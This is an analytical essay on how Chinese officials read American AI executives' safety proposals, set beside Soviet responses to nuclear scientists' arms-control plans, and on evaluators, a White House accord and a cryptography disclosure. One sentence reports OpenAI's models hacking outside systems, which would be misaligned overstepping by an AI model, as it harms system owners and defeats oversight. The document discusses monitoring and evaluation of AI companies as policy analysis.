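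A reader who accepts this can believe that Amodei is entirely sincere and still pay him little attention, because his wishes won't decide what the United States does. That is a better reason to watch only the US government than the claim that executives are liars. This reasoning may also rest partly on Chinese experience. ChinaTalk found that many Chinese observers think China settled years ago whether companies could set limits on military use, by never pretending that they could.

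### Chinese writers who tell the companies apart

Guo gave one answer about three executives, but Chinese-language commentary often distinguishes between their companies. Anthropic has by far the worst reputation. ChinaTalk says Beijing sees Anthropic as the most hawkish AI company, because it has barred Chinese-controlled companies from its products since September 2025 and has pushed hardest in Washington for limits on China's computing power. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation on the same day that Hegseth summoned it to the Pentagon. The Chinese technology site 36Kr suggested that Anthropic was invoking the Chinese threat to win a contract dispute.

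In a column on Guancha, a nationalist site not known for going easy on American companies, writers publishing as 心智观察所 (Xinzhi Observatory) judged Anthropic more generously. They argued that its treatment of China and of the Pentagon came from the same belief, that very capable AI is dangerous in anyone's hands. In ChinaTalk's translation, Anthropic "draws red lines in both directions". They thought the company had helped promote the American story of competition with China, but that its basic worry was the spread of dangerous capabilities rather than any particular country. This view is very close to the separation reading.

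The same month that Amodei published his essay, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote a personal blog post that spread widely. He did not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to make advanced AI available to everyone, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. He compared that outcome to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but reports that comments on the post were overwhelmingly supportive and that the state-owned outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically. She worries that the Chinese who know American AI researchers best are concluding that those researchers are motivated only by hostility to China.

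Chinese commentators pay less attention to the other companies. Huxiu's careful reading of Nadella's post on pacing is an exception, but it focused on what Microsoft had promised rather than what the company wanted from China. There is plenty of evidence about how Chinese commentators see Anthropic, a little about OpenAI, and not enough to say much about Google or Microsoft.

Earlier coverage of Amodei was much friendlier. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (May 2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI, including one that Amodei published in January. Of these, 85% took no position on the essay they described. One popular account called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

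Part of the reason is that Chinese editors had removed the passages most likely to offend. Only 18% of the pieces about Amodei's essay mentioned competition between the United States and China. A financial news site published a nearly complete translation but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat, and a recruitment firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". The study attributes these changes mostly to choices by individual editors and writers, because the original essays were freely available and some outlets did discuss China openly.

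Many Chinese readers therefore saw the cooperation message in January with most of the leadership message cut out, while *Global Times* readers in September saw mostly the leadership message and little about cooperation. Officials can get the full text, but research by Sheehan, cited in the study, suggests that Chinese academics and journalists digest foreign debates and pass ideas on to regulators, so an edited version could still influence policy.

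### Talks that went ahead

Chinese leaders showed no sign of losing interest in the government talks due to begin about a week after Amodei's essay. They might have done so if they had taken the essay as proof that American talk of safety was a trap.

On 15 September, the day of Guo's second answer, Cui Tiankai told the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, that the two countries "should go ahead and build up" dialogue on AI. ABC News reported that he spoke of a growing need for cooperation. Cui, a former ambassador to Washington, no longer speaks for the government, but he would be unlikely to contradict it at such an event. The current head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks.

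The talks opened as planned, and the agreement on an incident channel followed within the week. On the 29th the current ambassador, Xie Feng, told *Newsweek* that China and the United States should jointly install "guardrails and brakes", according to China Daily's *US urged to collaborate more in the field of AI* (2026). He contrasted this with an arms race or an iron curtain. "Brakes" sounds a little like pacing, but he gave no detail and was talking about what governments should do.

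All this is strong evidence against the disguise reading, at least in its simplest form. Chinese officials clearly regard AI as dangerous for their own reasons. The same evidence gives weaker support to the claim that they accepted anything the companies had said, because the two leaders had agreed to the talks in May and China had reasons to hold them regardless of what Amodei published.

Meetings the companies attended are more direct evidence. A *Track II dialogue* brings together unofficial experts from two countries, often with their governments' knowledge. Sheehan recommends using these dialogues for less sensitive subjects and leaving more sensitive ones to officials. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had taken part in talks with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from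 Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the talks, and officials in Washington, London and Beijing knew about them. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part.

Chinese institutions with government backing would probably not have attended both meetings if Beijing had considered the companies' views worthless. The second meeting even took place in the month when Washington tightened its chip controls. But attending required very little of China, and its experts may have come mainly to learn about American models. The talks also took place before OpenAI blocked Chinese developers and before Anthropic became known in China chiefly as an opponent. They show that Chinese experts were willing to deal with the companies directly in 2023, but they don't show that the experts would do so now.

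The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023, mostly brings together senior scientists and policy experts, so it reveals little about companies. It does help readers judge the danger separately from the people warning about it. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Two and a half years later, Amodei named self-improving AI as the first danger in his essay, and the *Global Times* accused him of hypocrisy.

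Xiao Qian, who has criticised Anthropic's motives, is vice dean of an institute headed by Xue Lan. In April 2026, Xue took part in a panel on AI and human extinction hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders. Their positions are compatible, since distrusting an American company's motives doesn't rule out discussing the risk of extinction with Americans.

### How much the public replies can settle

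Official Chinese statements have several audiences too. Guo's first answer is available on the website of the Chinese embassy in Sierra Leone. At the same briefing, he promoted Xi's proposal for an open-source AI community among the BRICS countries, a group of large developing economies. His call for AI that is "open and inclusive" and "for all" was therefore also meant for governments that China hopes will use its models. He might have said much the same even if his colleagues privately admired Amodei's essay.

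Editorials in the *Global Times* are a poor guide to what Chinese diplomats will do. The Chinese government agreed to an incident channel less than two weeks after the newspaper denounced Amodei's plan. The newspaper needs to appeal to its readers, and its reporters choose which scholars to interview and which of their remarks to print. Scholars who want to keep advising officials or stay out of trouble may also sound more hostile in a state newspaper than they would in private.

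Discussions among Chinese intelligence agencies and senior leaders remain secret. The agencies and leaders may well disagree about American AI companies, as their American counterparts did about the Soviet Union.

Given those limits, the disguise reading is the least accurate account of the government's view, although it describes the *Global Times* editorial fairly well. The Washington-only reading is right about whom Beijing negotiates with, but it goes too far. A science ministry's newspaper studied Anthropic's job advertisements, which suggests that someone cared what Anthropic wanted. The leadership reading best describes Chinese opinion of Anthropic. Hardly any of these writers doubt that Amodei wants America to stay ahead, but many doubt that he wants to cooperate. That is reasonable, because the chip controls are already in place and there is no cooperation yet.

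For the government as a whole, the evidence best supports a modest form of the separation reading, in which Chinese officials reject the case for an American lead, accept that AI is dangerous, and discuss the danger with Washington rather than with the companies. This reading is probably somewhat more likely than not to be correct, but it rests heavily on one follow-up answer by one spokesman. This judgment would be much firmer if a Chinese official responded to a specific proposal from a company, such as embedded evaluators, or treated a company differently because it had offered China better terms. Altman had offered better terms on 11 September, when he suggested a pact that would keep either country from getting too far ahead. Reuters named him in its question three days later, and Guo gave the same answer for him as for Amodei.

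## Nuclear weapons scientists who argued for arms control

Chinese officials' private views of Amodei or Altman will probably stay secret for decades. Historians know more about how Moscow judged the physicists who built the first nuclear weapons and then argued for limiting them, because Soviet archives partly opened from the 1990s. The historian David Holloway warned in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) that the most important collections from Stalin's time remained closed, although officials had given individual scholars selected documents. More documents have come out since, but the lack of a Soviet record of something is still weak evidence that it didn't happen.

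### Niels Bohr's private appeals

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from his occupied country in 1943 and advised the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He expected an arms race after the war. To prevent it, he wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the bomb and start negotiating over how to control it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Bohr asked for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security in his memorandum of July 1944. He did not explain in it how inspections would work or what would happen to existing weapons.

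Bohr saw Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, with help from Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, according to CERN Courier, but Churchill was angry, and his view prevailed. In September the two leaders rejected Bohr's idea in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) and ordered enquiries into his activities. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes". But Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, wrote in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that neither he nor General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, saw much danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the project's more secret parts.

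Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, were already reporting on the project, so Stalin would have learned little about the bomb from Bohr's plan. He might still have learned that his allies were willing to share what they believed was a secret.

Bohr eventually put his case to Moscow, but not in the way he had hoped. In November 1945 Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police and oversaw the Soviet bomb project, sent a physicist named Yakov Terletsky to Copenhagen with a secret police colonel and an interpreter. Beria (1945) explained in *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* that Bohr was known as a progressive and a firm believer in exchanging scientific results, which "gave us grounds" for the approach.

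Terletsky brought questions from Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, and other physicists. Most were about reactors and separating uranium, and Bohr often replied that he did not know. But when Terletsky asked about defences against the bomb, Bohr said the only one was international control over all countries. According to *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945), the Soviet record of his answers, he added that every scientist who had worked on the bomb was indignant that it had become the property of politicians. He also said that Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, had stopped working on it in protest. That was wrong, since Oppenheimer was soon drafting the American government's plan for controlling atomic energy.

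In *Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning*, Kurchatov (1945) assessed Bohr's answers about physics. He wrote that one answer had completely satisfied the colleague who set the question, and that a remark about uranium deserved further study. Beria evidently believed Bohr was sincere, and he counted on that sincerity to get information. People who argue over whether a rival will believe a scientist tend to forget that the rival may believe the scientist and use that sincerity to extract information.

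### Two warnings from Chicago

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent a report to the government. One of them, Leo Szilard, had lobbied Washington in 1939 to start a bomb programme. The Franck Report argued that if the United States bombed Japan without warning, other countries would find it hard to trust its stated wish to abolish such weapons. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to foreign observers first, in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of senior scientists that included Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence replied within days that it could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

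On 17 July, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and refused them. Truman was in Germany for the Potsdam conference, and the petition apparently never reached him. The public saw neither document until after the war. Stalin may have heard about them from spies, but he could not take them as a signal because their recipients had kept them secret. In August, after the United States bombed Hiroshima, he launched a crash programme to build his own bomb.

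### From Oppenheimer's plan to Baruch's

By early 1946 the American government was taking international control seriously. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, set out what most people call the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the two officials who directed the work. Oppenheimer largely wrote it, having first taught his co-authors the physics. (Three of the other four were executives, of a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric.)

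The report argued that inspections alone would fail, because if countries ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess the purpose of each one. It proposed that an international authority own the mines and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb, leaving national governments with safer work such as running power stations. Anyone else who enriched uranium would be breaking the rules, regardless of their stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across countries, so that no country would have a large head start if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases, but would keep working on them until the authority existed.

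Part of the scheme relied on Oppenheimer's belief that suppliers could "denature" reactor fuel to make it useless in weapons, but this turned out not to be possible in the way he hoped.

Truman then gave the job of presenting the American position to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, explains that the original report had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on punishment for violators and wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the plan also changed so that private industry would keep the mining and refining, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources while the United States revealed nothing comparable.

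The survey gave the United States what Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden veto, since it could learn what the Soviets had and then walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would destroy its stockpile at the end, once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build a bomb.

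Baruch presented the plan at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed almost the reverse. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, although only the United States had any. UN committees would supervise the ban, and the veto would stay.

On 1 July 1946 the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, with Soviet observers present, and on the 25th it set off another underwater. *Pravda* said the tests had undermined belief in American talk of atomic disarmament. The navy had planned them long before Baruch spoke, but that probably mattered little in Moscow. The American stockpile also grew, from about seven bombs at the start of 1946 to more than 100 in 1949.

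### What Moscow objected to

Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946, Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a way to keep the American atomic monopoly, and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote privately to Molotov and Beria that the Soviet position was weak because the Soviets seemed to oppose any verification at all. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies.

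Holloway attributes this to political calculation rather than a change of heart. Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly while Soviet scientists caught up, so he needed a respectable alternative to the Baruch Plan, whether or not he thought an agreement possible. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The proposals failed because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

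Baruch's changes probably weakened the American case, but the two sides would probably have failed to agree without them. Oppenheimer's version avoided some of Moscow's best objections and would have shared out the plants. But it also required foreign staff to run Soviet mines, and Stalin did not want foreigners inspecting anything. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to prevent an agreement. In an archival history summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko blame both governments. They argue that Stalin was sure the Americans meant to use the bomb against him, and that Truman found cooperation would be political suicide once the public heard about Soviet spies. American Diplomacy's review, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2009), found their book speculative in places.

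The Soviet objections reflected distrust of the American government, not of the scientists. Molotov attacked the government for wanting to keep its atomic monopoly. When Albert Einstein called for a world government in 1947, four leading Soviet scientists published an open letter that treated him as well-meaning but mistaken, and said his idea would serve American capitalists whatever he intended. Soviet scientists could not safely say anything else at the time, so the letter is better evidence of the official line than of what they thought. But the official line is what matters here, and it accepted that an American could sincerely propose a plan that was still a trap for the Soviet Union.

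Soviet journalists were more critical of Irving Langmuir, a General Electric chemist who linked international control to American scientific progress. In October 1945, after visiting Moscow that summer, he warned American legislators about Soviet scientific progress and argued that international control would never come about if America stood still while Russia advanced. TASS, the Soviet news agency, called this an attempt to frighten Congress and spread slander. Amodei's argument that a lead makes cooperation possible is close to Langmuir's, and the *Global Times* responded to it much as TASS had to Langmuir's.

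### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb, potentially a thousand times more powerful. All eight members at the meeting, including Oppenheimer, the chairman, advised against a rush to develop it.

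They disagreed about what to do instead. Six, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should set an example by never building the weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and pointed out that instruments abroad would probably detect a test if anyone cheated. Their proposal was stronger because it would have committed other countries too and included a way to check compliance. The committee was not pacifist, and recommended making more ordinary atomic bombs in the same report.

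Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. The report was secret, so Moscow never had to respond to it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that he believed Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on in both cases. Soviet scientists had been working on the weapon since 1948 and tested one in August 1953. Sakharov was guessing about Stalin's reaction, but he was working on the Soviet program at the time. He later became the best-known Soviet critic of the arms race, so he had little reason to make American restraint look foolish.

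In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, and the charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. For Soviet officials, this was evidence that he had meant what he said, but also that he no longer had any influence.

### The test ban and the Geneva experts

By 1957 weapons scientists were lobbying both for and against a ban on nuclear tests. In June, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, founders of the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, met President Eisenhower with a colleague to argue against a ban. They said that a few more years of testing would produce bombs with almost no radioactive fallout, and that the Soviets could violate a ban by testing in secret. Eisenhower repeated the claim about fallout to reporters two days later. Livermore existed to design new weapons and needed to test them, so of all the nuclear scientists, Teller and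 Lawrence were the most like executives protecting a product.

Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos and later worked on the hydrogen bomb despite his doubts about it, supported a ban on nuclear tests. In early 1958 he chaired a government panel, which concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect all tests except small underground ones. That April, Eisenhower's science advisers told the president that a ban was in America's interest, partly because it would preserve a technical lead that the country would otherwise lose within a few years. So even supporters of the ban privately made a version of the argument that America should keep its lead.

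The Soviet government wanted a test ban, and in March, just after finishing a series of tests, it announced that it would stop testing. Eisenhower proposed that experts first work out whether a ban could be policed, and on 1 July scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva. Lawrence was in the American delegation until he fell ill.

The experts considered detecting tests by sound waves, radioactive debris, radio signals and earth tremors. Underground tests were the hardest to identify, because a small one looks like an earthquake. After seven weeks they agreed on a system of about 170 land stations and ten ships, which they thought could usually identify explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the site of any tremor that remained suspicious. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to negotiate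 a treaty and suspend testing for a year. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing by early November.

American underground tests that October suggested that many more earthquakes would look like explosions than the experts had thought. When the American delegation brought the new figures to Geneva in January 1959, the Soviets suspected a pretext for backing out. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Bethe had to explain this to the Soviet delegation. He later wrote that he had been deeply embarrassed, because it implied that Americans thought the Soviets capable of cheating on a massive scale.

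The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. In 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, in space and underwater. The Geneva experts had helped most with these tests, which each country could detect from outside the others' territory. The ban did not cover underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections. The Soviets had offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven.

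### When scientists moved Soviet policy

The strongest case for scientists' influence comes from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who studied the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists from both blocs that began in 1957. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes a 1972 Soviet assessment drafted for the leadership of the Academy of Sciences. According to the assessment, Pugwash proposals contributed to six agreements, including the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and the meetings were valuable because people who understood the problems could talk there and then unofficially inform their governments.

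The document came from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant in Pugwash, who had good reason to make the meetings sound useful. According to Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Evangelista said in 1994 that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope.

Missile defence is the more persuasive example, because the Soviets initially supported it. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, American scientists argued that defences would only drive each country to build more missiles. This puzzled the Soviet participants, who thought that defending people was obviously good. The Soviet premier said much the same to President Johnson as late as 1967, but five years later his government signed the treaty limiting missile defences. Scientists were not the only reason, but their argument was useful because Soviet engineers could check the calculations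 themselves without having to trust Americans.

Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to hear from the scientists. In July 1985 he declared a halt to Soviet nuclear tests, which the Reagan administration declined to join. In a review of Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, Abrams (2001) accepts that this decision came at least partly from the scientists and other campaigners rather than from the Soviet foreign and defence ministries. The following summer, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed American seismometers near the main Soviet test site, in what is now Kazakhstan.

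Evangelista also lists what helped and hindered cooperation. Rough equality in weapons made both governments readier to cooperate. The cost of the arms race and memories of the Second World War pushed the Soviets towards restraint. Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, whereas American scientists had to compete with everyone else for it. Disputes over Vietnam, Afghanistan and human rights made cooperation harder. He asks, without answering, whether Chinese scientists have the same access to their leaders today.

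### When the builders were believed

| Episode | Did the proposal reach Moscow? | Could Moscow check it? | Was a government ready to act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr, 1944 | No | It had no details to check | No | Enquiries into Bohr |
| Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch, 1946 | Yes, in public | Only by admitting foreigners | Neither, on terms the other could accept | Arms race |
| Hydrogen bomb advice, 1949 | No | Partly, by detecting tests | No | Both countries built it |
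| Geneva experts, 1958 | Yes, in closed technical talks | Yes, except small underground tests | Both | Three-year halt, then a partial ban |
| Missile defence, 1964–72 | Yes, through Pugwash | Yes, by calculation | Both, eventually | Treaty |
| Seismometers, 1986 | Yes, through the Soviet Academy | Yes | Only the Soviet government | American instruments in the Soviet Union |

Private channels helped in the later cases because they let Soviet scientists change their minds without embarrassing anyone and then report to people in power. They helped much less when nobody in power wanted an agreement. For example, Beria used Bohr's private talk with Terletsky for espionage.

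The proposals that worked also required little trust, at least in the parts that lasted. But a willing government seems to have mattered most. Other countries could largely have verified compliance with Fermi and Rabi's proposal, but it failed because Truman did not want it. Six episodes are too few to establish a rule, especially since most of the failures came before Stalin's death and the successes came after it. Stalin might have rejected any proposal, and his successors might have agreed to arms control without Pugwash.

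### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

AI executives have often cited this history. Altman told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he shared a birthday with Oppenheimer, and paraphrased him as saying that technology happens because it is possible. That year, a reporter from the same newspaper visited Anthropic and met employees who compared themselves to modern Oppenheimers. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI would reshape policy as nuclear weapons had reshaped geopolitics. After his September essay, Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026) reported that he wanted talks with China like those that had limited nuclear arms.

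Amodei's chosen model, the SALT agreements of the 1970s, does not fit his proposal well. The United States and the Soviet Union signed them after the Soviets had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, and Evangelista says that equality helped make cooperation possible. Amodei wants similar limits while the United States stays well ahead. The closest nuclear precedent for that is 1946, when the United States had a monopoly and offered to give it up last. The 1963 test ban is more encouraging, since the United States then had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. But that treaty did not stop the Soviets from building more, so it did not require them to stay behind.

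Critics of the companies draw other lessons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but she finds one useful. An American president can launch nuclear weapons on his own authority, and the heads of a few AI companies can similarly decide on their own to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. Common Dreams' opinion piece *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and a moral duty to use it. The record from 1944 to 1950 suggests that they had the duty but less influence than the piece claims. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, focuses instead on the nuclear freeze movement, the mass campaign of the early 1980s. That fits Evangelista's finding that popular activism favoured restraint mainly in the United States, where scientists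 had less access.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out several ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Once a country can survive an attack and strike back, extra nuclear weapons add little, so it has a natural place to stop, but nobody has found a similar point in AI. People had also seen what happened to Hiroshima, while the attack on Hugging Face was alarming but killed no one.

Unlike AI executives who hold shares in their companies, the nuclear scientists did not own the technology they developed. They worked for the government, or for universities and companies under government contract. Most of them never campaigned for American dominance either, although Teller came close and the committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb wanted more fission bombs. No one could plausibly accuse Bohr or Szilard of proposing arms control for profit. Soviet leaders still rejected the plans, because they were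 judging the government that would carry them out. If China's leaders reason the same way, an AI executive who gave away all his shares would look more honest but might not persuade them any better.

Because their companies own the models, AI executives do have more control over their technology than the nuclear scientists had. Oppenheimer could advise Truman against building the hydrogen bomb, but once Truman had decided, the laboratories built it. Amodei and Altman can decline to train a model or keep one off the market, as both their companies have done. A rival can learn more from such a decision than from a committee's secret advice, if it can tell that the decision was about safety and that the government has not taken the model for itself.

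## What a company can promise and what only its government can

Anthropic and OpenAI can decide what to do with their own models, but they can't promise that the US government will let China buy chips, or that the Pentagon will leave alone a model they have decided to withhold.

A speaker has the *capacity to commit* to something if he controls whether it happens. If he lacks that control, even a sincere promise should not reassure a rival much. For example, a tenant can promise his neighbours to keep his music down, but he can't promise that the building won't be sold, because that is the landlord's decision.

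The promises that matter to Beijing fall into three groups, depending on who would have to keep them.

| Who would have to keep it | Promise | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone | Let outside evaluators in and publish what they find | Anthropic began doing so in the autumn |
| The company alone | Refuse a use, or hold back a model | Anthropic refused two military uses and delayed Mythos |
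| The company and its competitors | Develop AI at a slower common pace | Several chief executives endorsed the idea |
| Governments | Loosen chip controls | Washington tightened them in November |
| Governments | Limit AI development by treaty | Washington and Beijing agreed to keep talking |
| Governments | Never seize a model or force a company to supply one | Washington threatened to force Anthropic in February |

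A company can keep or break some promises without anyone else's involvement. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever came to believe that nobody could do so safely. Anthropic could certainly keep that promise, but it would also decide whether that condition had been met.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei proposed *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with employee-like access to an AI company. They would report incidents, check whether the company followed its own safety practices, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and called embedding them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

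Six days after his essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. Anthropic admitted that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture even though it said pooled or government funding would be better.

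On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove sensitive details.

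Both halves of that bargain mattered within three weeks. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR had kept the right to say so and to say whether its findings depended on what was missing.

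An evaluator that disagrees in public is much more useful than one that only praises, so this is a better start than critics expected. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had answered with a flat no, arguing that METR had too few staff and close social ties to the AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. METR's November review partly answers the concern about independence, but not the one about revocation. The comparison with banks fails on this point because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

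A Chinese official could confirm from this that outsiders work at Anthropic and have contradicted it, but he could not check the evidence himself. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which include Chinese ones. The evidence that would best show Beijing how fast Anthropic is moving might also help Chinese companies catch up. Nuclear inspectors largely avoid this problem because they can weigh plutonium without learning how to design a warhead. AI inspectors will need a similar method, and METR's practice of publishing its conclusions and describing what it had to leave out is an early attempt at one.

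To match Anthropic's offer in substance, as Altman promised to do, OpenAI would have to tell outsiders who its evaluators are, what they can see and who may redact their reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Evaluators who could talk to staff might have heard those warnings, which is a good reason to want them inside the company.

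Altman also promised that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", another promise the company can keep on its own. The delay need not slow OpenAI's research, because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that they agreed companies should have:

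1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

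The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as more or less settled.

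Pichai's signature commits Google more firmly than Hassabis's support for pacing did, but to something much smaller. None of the four layers limits how fast anyone develops AI, which is presumably why Zuckerberg could sign. According to Leicht and Singer, a shared pace would require the companies to agree on what to measure, such as what their models can do or how much computing power goes into developing new ones. The companies would also need a way to catch cheating, and the government would have to want the result and remove legal barriers to it. Leicht warned that if one major developer stayed out, the world would face almost as much risk as before. The accord could help catch cheating, and the signatories could discuss the other requirements at the regular meetings on safety standards that they agreed to hold.

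A Chinese official would find the accord harder to check than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. He could look for the new board committees in the filings of publicly traded companies. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and he might never learn what they found. The executives also made their promise to Trump, who has no obvious reason to complain on China's behalf if they break it.

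### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The US standards agency NIST published those standards to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

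The companies had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

This would look like responsible disclosure to most security researchers. Someone who finds a flaw normally tells whoever can fix it and waits before telling anyone else. No single organisation maintains the internet's cryptography, but NIST sets many of the standards the world uses, so the US government was a sensible place to start. The companies also moved up their own switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027, which suggests they took the problem seriously.

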